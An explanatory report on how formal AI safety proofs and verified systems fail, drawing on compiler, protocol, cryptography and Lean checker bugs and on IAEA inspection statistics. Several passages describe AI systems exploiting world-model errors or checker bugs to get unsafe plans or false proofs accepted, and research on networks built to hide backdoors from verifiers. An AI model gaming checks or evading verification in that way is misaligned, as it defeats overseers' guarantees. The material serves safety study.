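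Suppose the engineers have proved that the probability of an overflow in 10,000 minutes is at most 10⁻⁹, and their model is off by one in a million per minute. Then:

*Tε = 10,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.01*

The true probability could be as high as about 1%, ten million times the proven figure. The error per minute would have to be below 10⁻¹³ to add no more than another 10⁻⁹. The formula's worst case can occur. If the model predicts no risk of a flood but leaves out a fault that occurs with probability ε each minute and always causes an immediate flood, the added risk is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

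This failure is graceful in the sense that halving the error roughly halves the added risk. An inspectorate that could keep the risk of disaster to 1% might be rightly proud. But anyone who had relied on the figure of 10⁻⁹, perhaps to approve a million such tanks, would have been badly misled.

The formula can also fail to show that a safe system is safe. If the model predicts an inflow of exactly 50 litres and the true inflow is always 50.1, the prediction is never exactly right, so ε is 1 and the bound is useless. The tank is still safe, because the controller reads the gauge again every minute and its safety margin is much larger than 0.1 litres. Total variation works well for measuring rare surprises but poorly for small, constant inaccuracies, where the size of the margin matters more.

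### Unknown and adversarial errors

To use the formula, somebody has to know ε. Even in the easiest case, where faults strike at random and the engineers notice every one, they would need to watch for about 3 million minutes (nearly six years) without seeing a fault to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million per minute. For a rate of 10⁻¹³, they would need 57 million years. An estimate that low can only come from theory or from data on many individual components, and it could be wrong for all the reasons that Ord and colleagues give. If the engineers don't know about the hose, they have no ε for it.

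The formula also requires ε to hold in every state and for every action, so an average from testing is not enough. Suppose the valve sticks open once in a million uses. If this happens at random, the tank will probably be fine for years. But an intruder who learns how to make the valve stick can do so when the tank is nearly full. The model is then wrong with probability close to 1, and the bound no longer limits the risk.

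An AI that searches for plans that score well in the world model can find the model's errors without any help from an intruder. Suppose one plan in a million is dangerous but wrongly rated as both safe and highly profitable. A random choice would almost never land on such a plan. An AI that considers ten million plans would find about ten of them on average, and it would prefer them to plans that are rated correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues say that designers should assume conditions will change, partly because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

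A proof can protect against adversaries if its model includes everything they can do. Moon and Varshney's theorem covers a malicious AI as well as a helpful one, so it doesn't matter which requests are likely. Within the model, such a proof is better than any amount of testing. But an adversary has a strong incentive to look for an attack the model leaves out, and a probability based on ordinary use is of very little help in predicting whether it will find one.

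### The dispute over world models and specifications

Dickson argues that proofs can only be about a simplified and uncertain picture of the world, never the world itself. Deriving a guarantee about the world would also require detailed and complete data about its current state. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing tool Hypothesis, makes a similar complaint in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He says of the guaranteed safe AI architecture that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why, though he still calls formal verification an important part of the portfolio.

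Ammann's main reply is that a model can be true without being exact. If it places the temperature somewhere below 50 degrees, it is correct whether the actual temperature is 20 or 45. The proof needs a sound over-approximation, which is a model that includes everything that can happen and possibly many things that can't. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this cautious kind of model.

This largely answers the point about complete data. The tank's engineers don't need to know the inflow to the nearest litre, or even the exact starting level, as long as that level is no more than 990. It also shows that "the map is not the territory" is not enough of an objection on its own. However, no proof can establish that the model allows everything that can happen. The engineers have to argue for that from measurements and experience, which is what Hatfield-Dodds means when he says that the problem has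 moved. Ammann's own example shows how easy it is to fall short. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber of the bat, and the robot beats most human players. The simulation is very useful, but as Ammann notes, it has no certified limit on its error, so nobody has shown that it is sound.

More cautious assumptions also restrict what the controller can do. If the engineers allow for an inflow of 500 litres a minute, the controller can open the valve only when the tank is at most half full. If they allow for more than 1,000 litres a minute, it can never open the valve. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that over-approximations can be both sound and informative enough to be useful. They can be for a tank, but no one has produced one for a general-purpose AI that talks to people,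 and Dalrymple and colleagues explain why it will be hard. An accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to artificial general intelligence, so they suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one. But if that set includes everything a person might do after talking to an AI, it will almost certainly include something terrible.

Ammann proposes limiting what the AI can convey by requiring it to prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so it could use at most one bit of information to influence anyone. However, few useful questions have only one acceptable answer. Ammann allows that designers could relax the rule and limit how much choice the AI has instead. She also agrees that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety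 formally. She recommends it for subjects that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

The hardest test of these arguments is Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for DNA synthesisers that run only when given a safety proof. Dickson objects that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level, and Hatfield-Dodds compares the proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann and Omohundro each give a different reply.

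To show that a virus cannot infect humans, Ammann would over-approximate the danger. She would check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and reject any that might help it get in, accepting that this would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. This requires far less than simulating a body, though, as she acknowledges, it is still beyond current capabilities. The proof would also cover only human infection, so a virus that destroys wheat would pass.

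Omohundro would change the specification. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would establish only that the machine makes nothing else. This is a much better answer to the charge that the proposal is impossible, because matching a sequence against a list requires no biology. Hatfield-Dodds could fairly respond that the board now has to solve the hard problem. If it approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it and the theorem will still be true. Even so, it is better to have the problem in a list, which experts can read and correct, than inside a neural network.

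Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Ammann adds that other people can then audit them. This is an advantage over an informal assurance, because an outsider can ask the tank's engineers how they know that the inflow never exceeds 50 litres. But nobody can audit an assumption that the engineers never realised they were making, such as that gardeners stay away from the hatch, because it isn't written in the model. The reply also shows only that proof is no worse than its rivals in this respect, which is not enough to justify a figure like 10⁻⁹.

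They also argue that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this is possible only in a world that a model can describe accurately. That may be true, but it would show only that the AI has such a model, and a safety proof needs one that people can check.

Cryptography suggests another way to handle doubtful assumptions. Cryptographers cannot prove that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but very hard to reverse) exist. They treat their existence as a standard assumption, derive the security of many systems from it, and rely on the whole field to look for weaknesses. AI safety proofs could likewise share a short list of assumptions about physics or hardware. Years of failed attacks on a shared assumption are good evidence for it, but if it is false, every proof that depends on it loses its guarantee at once. Most assumptions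 in a world model are also too local to receive this scrutiny. For example, no research community will spend decades testing whether a particular pipe carries at most 50 litres a minute.

Dickson also doubts that guarantees about the world could last long. Ammann answers that short guarantees are still useful, since the operators can shut the system down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it for another period. Shorter periods make each proof easier and reduce T in the formula above. But a hundred periods of 100 minutes still add up to 10,000 minutes, so the total possible error is still 1% unless the operators learn something at each renewal that lets them correct the model.

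Omohundro puts the burden on the critics. He argues that proof does not make safety easy, but that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe because powerful AI will find and exploit every weakness. If he is right, that is a reason to want proofs and to keep AI away from equipment that lacks them, but it is not evidence that anyone can write the world models.

The research programme has since moved towards the areas where world models are easiest to write. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach, formerly under Dalrymple and now under Ammann. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the next applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA (2025) attributes the change to the need to make an impact sooner and to the faster feedback in information technology, and does not present it as a concession to critics.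 Still, a world model of a program or a chip has far fewer outside events to account for than one of a hospital or a city.

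## How verified systems have failed in practice

Programs and chips are easier to model than hospitals or cities, and engineers have been proving properties of them for decades. The record of those proofs is therefore a good test of the premise that a proof with a false assumption fails silently and completely. The record covers compilers, network software, encryption and the proof checkers themselves.

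### Bugs around the proven code

A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions that a processor can run, so a compiler bug can turn a correct program into an incorrect one. CompCert is a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that its central stages preserve a program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it alongside ten other compilers. Their tool wrote random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If two compiled versions of the same program printed different results, at least one of the compilers had a bug.

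"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to more than 325 bug reports. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert had six silent mistranslations in its unverified front end, the part that reads the source code. Two more bugs came from its formal model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The next tool in the chain rejected the oversized number, so the user got an error message instead of a silent mistranslation.

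Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the middle of CompCert, where the proof applied, but they found 49 in the corresponding part of GCC and 75 in that of LLVM, two open-source compilers. Partly in response to their reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the code that had failed. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues could no longer find a mistranslation in the development version after testing it for about six years of processor time.

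Distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and must agree even when one of them crashes, show a similar pattern. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues report 16 bugs in three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. None was in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, although the search took more than eight months and specifically included protocol bugs. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are much bigger and have many more users.

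Eleven of the 16 bugs involved the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. For example, Verdi's developers assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request. When a read returned only part of it, the server crashed. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang, which users would notice, but others were silent. If a temporary fault stopped Verdi from opening its saved data after a restart, it ran as though the data had never existed and gave clients wrong answers.

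One of the 11 is hard to classify as a failure of either proven or unproven code. The crash occurred in a function that a tool had generated from verified code. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not cover memory use, and the function ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

Two bugs were in specifications. A test in Chapar could never fail because the condition it checked was always true. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The server did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug, because they had never meant to promise exactly-once behaviour, and they added a comment to the code to clarify this.

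The other three bugs were in the verification tools. The worst was in IronFleet's build tool. If the underlying prover crashed, the tool reported that the program had passed, even if the program asserted something false. The prover did fail to run, because IronFleet came with incompatible libraries. No warning appeared, and the build took about as long as usual. The guarantee failed silently and completely, as the premise predicts.

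Yet Fonseca and colleagues found nothing wrong with IronFleet's protocol code. They explain that verified code misbehaves only when a programmer makes a mistake and an error in the specification or the verifier happens to hide it. A broken verifier removes the guarantee without adding bugs to the program. The developers confirmed all 16 problems, although they disputed whether the IronFleet omission was a bug. They had fixed six by the time the study appeared.

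*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a 2026 test in which an agent running Anthropic's Claude tried to break lean-zip, a data-compression library. Ten AI agents had written the library in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose kernel checks proofs written by people or AIs. They had also used Lean to prove that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. The tester first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent would give up if it learned the code was verified. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of malformed inputs, for about 19 hours.

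Fuzzing found no memory fault in the verified code in 105,823,818 executions. If the inputs had been a random sample, this would mean with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in 100 million cause such a fault. As with the tank's sticking valve, this rate is weak evidence about deliberate attacks, though fuzzers do steer towards unusual behaviour.

The agent found two faults elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens archive files, which had no theorems about it. That code relied on the size stated in a file, so a false size could make it run out of memory. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. When a program asked for an extremely large amount of memory, the runtime could set aside far too little, and data would spill into memory that belonged to something else. Every version of Lean up to April 2026 had this fault, and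 a fix was awaiting approval when the tester wrote about it. This is a shared failure because a proof about one program does not protect against a defect in the runtime that all Lean programs use.

### Two failures in cryptography

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key. It then encrypts each piece of data with that key and a counter called a nonce. A nonce must never repeat under the same key, because an eavesdropper might then be able to work out the data. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) describes two sets of proofs about this design. The first, from a 2005 paper, showed that the four-message handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with the messages. The second showed that the encryption is secure, provided that nonces never repeat.

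*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that an attacker could make devices repeat nonces. WPA2 lets an access point resend a handshake message in case the first copy is lost. A device that received the message again could reinstall the same key and restart its nonce counter. The 2005 theorem was still true, because the attacker never learned the key. But the encryption proofs depended on a device installing the key only once, which nobody had proved. In his conference slides, Vanhoef (2017) stresses that there were separate proofs for the handshake and the encryption but none for the combination.

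By then the handshake was 14 years old and its proof was 12. Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* describes the effect as a total loss of the privacy WPA2 tries to provide. The exact damage depended on the equipment. According to a conference briefing, *Key Reinstallation Attacks: Breaking the WPA2 Protocol*, an attacker could read traffic under one of WPA2's encryption options and also insert forged traffic under two others. Vanhoef and Piessens estimated that 31.2% of Android devices were vulnerable to an especially damaging version of the attack.

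Repairs were slow because each manufacturer had to update its own devices. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed their own first countermeasures and proposed better ones. Other researchers then built a formal model of WPA2 that covered more than the earlier proof and allowed nonces to repeat. They found the attack in the model without countermeasures, and proved that the keys stayed secret once certain countermeasures were added.

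OCB2 failed for a different reason. It is a cipher mode, a method for applying a basic cipher to long messages so that outsiders can neither read them nor alter them undetected. OCB2 appeared in 2004 with a claim of provable security and became part of an international standard in 2009. On 30 October 2018, Inoue and Minematsu (2018) reported a practical way to forge messages in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, but believed the contents of messages were still private. By 16 November, Iwata (2018) had shown how to recover the contents as well, in *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2*.

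The cause was a mistake in using an earlier result. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) explains that OCB2 relies on a component that is secure only under certain restrictions, which OCB2 does not always respect. The security claim for OCB2 was false, unlike the WPA2 theorems, which were true but left a gap between them. Human readers missed the mistake for 14 years. A proof checker is good at catching this kind of mistake because it accepts the use of a theorem only with a proof that the theorem's conditions hold.

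The damage was severe but contained. The attacks did not work on OCB1 or OCB3, the neighbouring versions of the design, and an attacker had to interfere actively to read messages. Inoue and colleagues proposed repairs that they could prove secure, while the standards body began to remove OCB2.

### Proof checkers that accepted false theorems

A bug in a proof checker can affect far more than a bug in one proof, because once a checker accepts one contradiction, someone can use it to prove any statement. Suppose a checker accepts that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by 1,200 gives 0 = 1,200, so a tank that contains 1,200 litres also contains none, and the checker would accept a proof that an overflowing tank is within its limit.

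Several bugs of this kind were found in Lean in the summer of 2026. Version 4.32.1, released on 22 July, fixed one that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). A malicious program could exploit the bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to get false proofs accepted. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

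On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to settle for nearly a century, is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that the "disproof" passed both Lean and Nanoda, a separate checker written in a different programming language.

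Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, later published a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers pushed a fix within an hour, and the repaired version, 4.32.2, is dated the same day. The release notes do not indicate how long the bug had been in the kernel.

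The bug was in how the kernel checked definitions of data types. For one complicated kind of definition, it checked a simplified version instead. That version left out any part of the original it did not use, so a meaningless expression in such a part could go unchecked. De Moura describes this as a mistake in the program, not in Lean's underlying logic. The part of Lean that processes ordinary source code would have rejected the expression, but Kumar's proof bypassed that part and sent the definition straight to the kernel.

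Nanoda checked the expression that Lean skipped, but because of an unrelated bug, it failed to check a name inside one kind of expression. The false proof put an expression of that kind in the place Lean skipped, so both programs accepted the proof.

Two checkers protect much better against accidents than against deception. If each independently misses one accidental error in a thousand, both will miss the same error only one time in a million. The compiler study supports this reasoning, since Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a test program. But an attacker needs only one suitable bug in each checker and a way to combine them. Suppose there is a 30% chance at any time that an attacker knows such a bug in a given checker. Again assuming independence, the chance of knowing one in both is 9%, which is lower than 30% but still far higher than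 one in a million.

The timing of the two discoveries may not have been independent either. Jeremy Chen had already reported the Nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported, so the false proof passed only an outdated version of Nanoda. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that AI models had recently become strong enough to find bugs of this kind. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developers had copied the relevant design from Lean's kernel.

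Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0, published on 10 August, list three more bugs that could let false proofs through and a fourth that possibly could. One of the three affected comparator unless the user also ran an external checker. A later repair dealt with the kernel's record of past comparisons. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes how a chance match between stored fingerprints could make the kernel accept a comparison that it would otherwise have rejected.

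Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a false proof that did not need a kernel bug. The security company was testing a code review method with GPT-5.6 when it found that two versions of a Lean function gave different answers in one extreme case. The function, which cuts pieces out of a text, had both a logical definition and a faster compiled version. Together, the two answers made a contradiction that could be used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, while Anthropic's genuine formal proof runs to 13 million lines.

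All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the fault. The developers merged a fix for its most dangerous part about three hours after the report and dealt with the rest within five days. This failure was also detectable, because Lean can list the assumptions a theorem depends on. For the false proof, the list included an extra assumption, in effect that the compiler could be trusted. A user who checked the list would have seen this warning, but the editor showed the same tick marks as for a sound proof.

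Other proof checkers besides Lean have had such faults. Researchers using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, formerly called Coq, the proof assistant used to verify Verdi and Chapar. The bugs do not show that anything proved about Verdi or Chapar is false. A bug would affect either system only if it had let a faulty step into that system's proof.

### Rounding errors in neural-network verifiers

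A neural-network verifier tries to prove a property of a trained network, for example that no tiny change to a photograph of a stop sign will make the network classify it as something else. Many verifiers treat the network's calculations as if they were exact. Computers round their results, however, and the order of the steps can then change the answer. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ just gives 10¹⁶, so:

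*(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1*

With exact numbers, both answers would be 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to refute verified claims about an ordinary trained network. They searched near a certified image and found inputs that the network misclassified, although the verifier had ruled this out. Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed networks to mislead a verifier. They could hide a backdoor, a trigger that changes the network's behaviour, so that rounding errors made the verifier miss it.

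Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that making a verifier allow for rounding is not enough to guarantee how the deployed network behaves. The verifier may put correct bounds on the exact answer, but the deployed network rounds at every step and may give an answer outside those bounds. Different hardware may also add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the result. Szász and colleagues built networks that detected such details of the system they ran on and changed their behavior accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also argue that a guarantee for the deployed network would take far more computation.

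Rounding errors in an honestly trained network are usually tiny and matter only when the network was already close to a wrong answer. But someone can build a network that amplifies these errors enough to make its certificate worthless.

### How silent and how complete the failures were

The record largely supports the premise that these failures are silent. Users of WPA2 and OCB2 had no sign of trouble for over a decade, and IronFleet's tool could report success without having verified anything. People found the flaws by testing the assumptions around the proof, with random programs, malformed files or a careful rereading of a component's conditions, so how long a flaw goes unnoticed depends a good deal on how hard people look for it. Much of this testing can be routine. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only the unverified parts and their connections to the verified code,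 and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

These cases give less support to the premise that such failures are complete. The WPA2 and OCB2 failures were close to complete for anyone within an attacker's reach. Most of the bugs in CompCert, Verdi and Chapar affected particular inputs or circumstances and left the rest of the system working. The checker bugs were complete in one sense, since they could make a checker accept a proof of any statement. But they posed little danger to people writing honest proofs, who would be very unlikely to stumble on the odd combination of expressions that the false Collatz proof required. The danger is greater with an AI that is rewarded whenever a checker accepts its proof, because it has an incentive to find that combination.

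Both of the famous false proofs were also easy to doubt. A mathematician who hears that a short file settles the Collatz conjecture will look for the trick. By contrast, a false certificate stating that a controller keeps a tank below 1,000 litres would look just like a true one, and few people would bother to read it.

Checker bugs are easier to recover from than other failures because people can recheck stored proofs. After a repair, anyone can run the old files through the new version to find the proofs that relied on the bug. This takes computing time but no new mathematics. Rechecking cannot undo anything that a wrongly approved system did in the meantime, and it does not help when the proof itself was sound, as the 2005 proof about Wi-Fi was.

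Failures in verified systems cluster outside the proven part, but this is less reassuring for AI than for the distributed systems. In those systems, the unverified code where the bugs occurred was typically only a few hundred lines, so testers could concentrate on it. For an AI that deals with people, the unverified part would include the whole world model, which would be far larger. Proof made the compilers and protocols much more reliable, but it did so where engineers could define "correct" precisely.

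### What selection bias does to the record

These cases are flaws that someone found and chose to publish. Nobody knows how many others remain, and Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how many bugs they missed. Attackers who find a flaw have reason to keep it secret, so the record probably underrepresents silent failures that did harm. It also leaves out most proofs that have worked without incident, because people rarely write papers about them.

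Where researchers look affects what they find. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, and say they may have undercounted bugs in other trusted parts, such as the operating system. But their long search for protocol bugs and the six years of processor time spent testing CompCert are evidence that the proven parts have few bugs, since both efforts found almost nothing there. The burst of Lean bugs found in 2026 probably came more from increased searching, much of it with AI, than from a decline in the kernel's quality.

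The failure record also depends on which systems get verified. Engineers tend to verify software that is small, well defined and important enough to justify the effort, and specialists usually do the work. Outsiders also scrutinize popular tools and standards, but they might not scrutinize one company's proof about its own AI system.

For these reasons, we can learn from the record where proofs tend to fail but not how often, so we can't use it to estimate the chance of a flaw in a given safety proof. Ord and colleagues' formula requires that probability, and the 1% figure was only an illustration. Estimating it would require choosing verified systems at random and searching each of them equally hard for flaws.

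## How nuclear inspectors calculate the chance of detection

Nuclear inspectors can choose containers of plutonium at random and measure what is inside, but nobody can choose verified systems at random and search them for flaws. Random sampling lets the IAEA calculate the chance of detection before anyone visits a plant, and how far it drops if fewer inspectors go. The premise that inspection weakens by measurable degrees comes largely from this arithmetic. The calculation works well for stored containers but badly for a large plant where plutonium flows through pipes.

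### What the inspectors try to detect

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets it at 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Both figures allow for material lost in processing.

Some specialists think 8 kg is too high. *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a weapon needs 1 to 6 kg of plutonium, depending on its yield and the skill of its makers. If these estimates are right, inspectors need to look for smaller losses, which are harder to detect.

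The timeliness goal is how soon inspectors aim to detect a loss. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives it as one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials inside spent fuel, and one year for uranium that needs further enrichment. The agency may set a longer goal for countries that have accepted its wider inspection powers and where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

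These goals are related to the time needed to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium that is already metal, one to three weeks for plutonium oxide, and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. The estimates assume that the bomb-makers have already built and tested everything else. A government that had done so could finish the parts within the month, so inspectors could meet their goal and still be too late to stop it.

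Inspectors need a false-alarm probability as well as a detection probability. The false-alarm probability is the chance that their statistics indicate missing material when nobody has taken any. A detection probability means little without it, because an inspectorate that accused everyone would detect every violation. Lyman traces the agency's guidelines of 90 to 95% detection with 5% false alarms to an advisory group in the 1970s. The current glossary gives 1% as an example of a suitable false-alarm probability.

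### Checking a sample of containers

Suppose a store has 300 sealed cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium. The operator gives the inspectors a list of the cans. Krawec suggests an equivalent inventory for data centres. Anyone who wants 8 kg must empty at least four cans, perhaps refilling them with something harmless. The inspectors choose some cans at random and measure them. Assume for now that their instrument always detects an emptied can.

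Let N be the number of cans, n the number the inspectors check and d the number of falsified cans. Any particular falsified can escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If the cans escape independently, the probability that all of them do is:

*β = (1 − n/N)^d*

Here β is the chance of a miss. To find how many cans the inspectors must check for a chosen β, take the d-th root of both sides and rearrange:

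*n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))*

If the inspectors accept a 10% chance of missing four falsified cans, then:

*n = 300 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) = 300 × (1 − 0.562) ≈ 131.3*

They must therefore check 132 cans. The formula is an approximation because the falsified cans' chances of being left out of the sample are not quite independent. If one is left out, the sample has to come from the remaining cans, so each of those is slightly more likely to be in it. Krieger and Burr examine the resulting error for the IAEA in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. In this example the exact answer is 131, so inspectors using the approximation check one extra can.

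If the budget shrinks and the inspectors can check only 100 cans, their chance of detection falls from 90% to 80%. With 60 cans it is about 59%, with 30 about 34%, and with 10 about 13%. This gradual decline is graceful failure, and the inspectors can calculate it in advance. At first the chance of detection falls more slowly than the number of cans checked, since checking a quarter fewer cans lowers it by only about a ninth.

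The 90% figure depends on the operator not knowing which cans the inspectors will choose. If a clerk leaks the list of 132 the day before, the operator can empty four of the other 168, and the chance of detection is zero, although the inspectors' paperwork would still show 90%. The operator might also borrow full cans from another plant for the day, which is one reason the agency sometimes inspects several plants at once.

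The chance of detection also depends on the instrument. Suppose it detects only 80% of the falsified cans it measures. Each falsified can then escapes detection with probability 1 − (0.44 × 0.8) = 0.648, and all four escape with probability 0.648⁴, or about 18%. The chance of detection is therefore about 82%, even though the inspectors have checked as many cans as the formula requires. The IAEA warns in its glossary that the detection probability achieved may be lower than the one used to set the sample size.

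The formula also assumes that every can holds the same amount. Jaech and Donoho (1989) acknowledge in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* that this is generally untrue to some extent, and Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017) study the effect in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans*. If a few of the cans hold 4 kg, a diverter needs to empty only two of them. Checking 132 cans then gives a 69% chance of detection instead of 90%. The chance is also 69% if all the cans hold 2 kg but 4 kg is enough for a bomb.

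A more patient diverter might take 80 grams from each of 100 cans. The sample would almost certainly include dozens of them, but each would be only 4% light, and an instrument with a 5% error would usually not detect the difference. Inspectors therefore check many cans with a quick instrument and a few with a very precise one. They also add up the small differences between the operator's figures and their own. Random errors tend to cancel in the total, so a steady shortfall may stand out. However, a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every time, so repeating the measurement does not reduce the error.

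### Material unaccounted for

In a reprocessing plant, workers dissolve spent fuel and separate out the plutonium. Inspectors have little to count while the plutonium moves through the plant as liquid or powder. *Unsafeguardable Enriching Uranium and Reprocessing Spent Fuel* calls bulk processing plants such as these the most demanding facilities for the agency to safeguard.

Inspectors approach such a plant as an accountant would. They add what came in to what was there at the start, subtract what left, and compare the result with what is there at the end. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

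*MUF = (starting inventory + receipts − shipments) − final inventory*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in spent fuel and ships out 7,900 kg. It should have 300 kg left, but the operator measures 292 kg. The MUF is 8 kg, or one significant quantity.

This is no reason to suspect theft, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA expects an error of about 1% (one standard deviation) when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its annual balance. On 8,000 kg, that is 80 kg. Even if nobody steals anything, the MUF will be more than 80 kg above or below zero in about one year out of three.

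The inspectors therefore need an alarm threshold. If the errors follow a normal distribution and nothing has been stolen, only 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above zero. A false-alarm probability of 5% puts the threshold at 1.645 × 80 kg, or about 132 kg. Stealing 8 kg raises the expected MUF by 8 kg, a tenth of a standard deviation, which raises the probability of an alarm from 5% to about 6%.

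To have a 95% chance of detection, the loss must be large enough that only 5% of results fall below the threshold. The expected MUF then has to be another 1.645 standard deviations higher:

*2 × 1.645 × 80 = 3.29 × 80 ≈ 263 kg*

That is about 33 significant quantities. A stricter false-alarm limit makes detection harder still:

| Plutonium taken | Chance of an alarm, 5% false alarms | Chance of an alarm, 1% false alarms |
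|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1% |
| 8 kg | 6% | 1.3% |
| 80 kg | 26% | 9% |
| 132 kg | 50% | 25% |
| 200 kg | 80% | 57% |
| 263 kg | 95% | 83% |

Lyman argues that the agency should tolerate more false alarms to improve detection, as people have done at airports since the attacks of 11 September 2001. This would help with large losses but not much with small ones. If the inspectors accepted a false alarm one year in five, they would still detect the theft of 8 kg of plutonium only 23% of the time. To detect it 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate, they would have to cut the measurement error from 80 kg to 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the plutonium going through the plant.

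The chance of detection declines smoothly as the loss gets smaller, as in the common argument, but at the size that matters most it is already only slightly above the false-alarm rate.

### Miller's criticism and the replies

Marvin Miller, a nuclear researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this criticism in 1990. According to Lyman, Miller considered the Rokkasho plant in Japan, designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and assumed a measurement error of 1% and one inventory a year. He found that a diversion would have to exceed 246 kg of plutonium before inspectors could be 95% confident that it was not a measurement error. This figure comes from the formula above, with slightly less plutonium going through the plant. Miller concluded that the agency could not meet its own detection goals at such plants. He thought it fair to judge the agency by those goals,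 partly because strict accounting also deters theft by employees.

The IAEA had in effect already accepted this calculation by using a weaker target, the "accountancy verification goal", based on what measurements at each plant could actually detect. Lyman reports that the term was missing from the revised criteria of 1991. Some people saw the omission as a move to stricter standards, but he suggests that it may also have hidden an embarrassing number. The IAEA still gives the 1% error in its current glossary, and acknowledges there that the chance of detecting this kind of diversion is low when a plant's throughput is very large.

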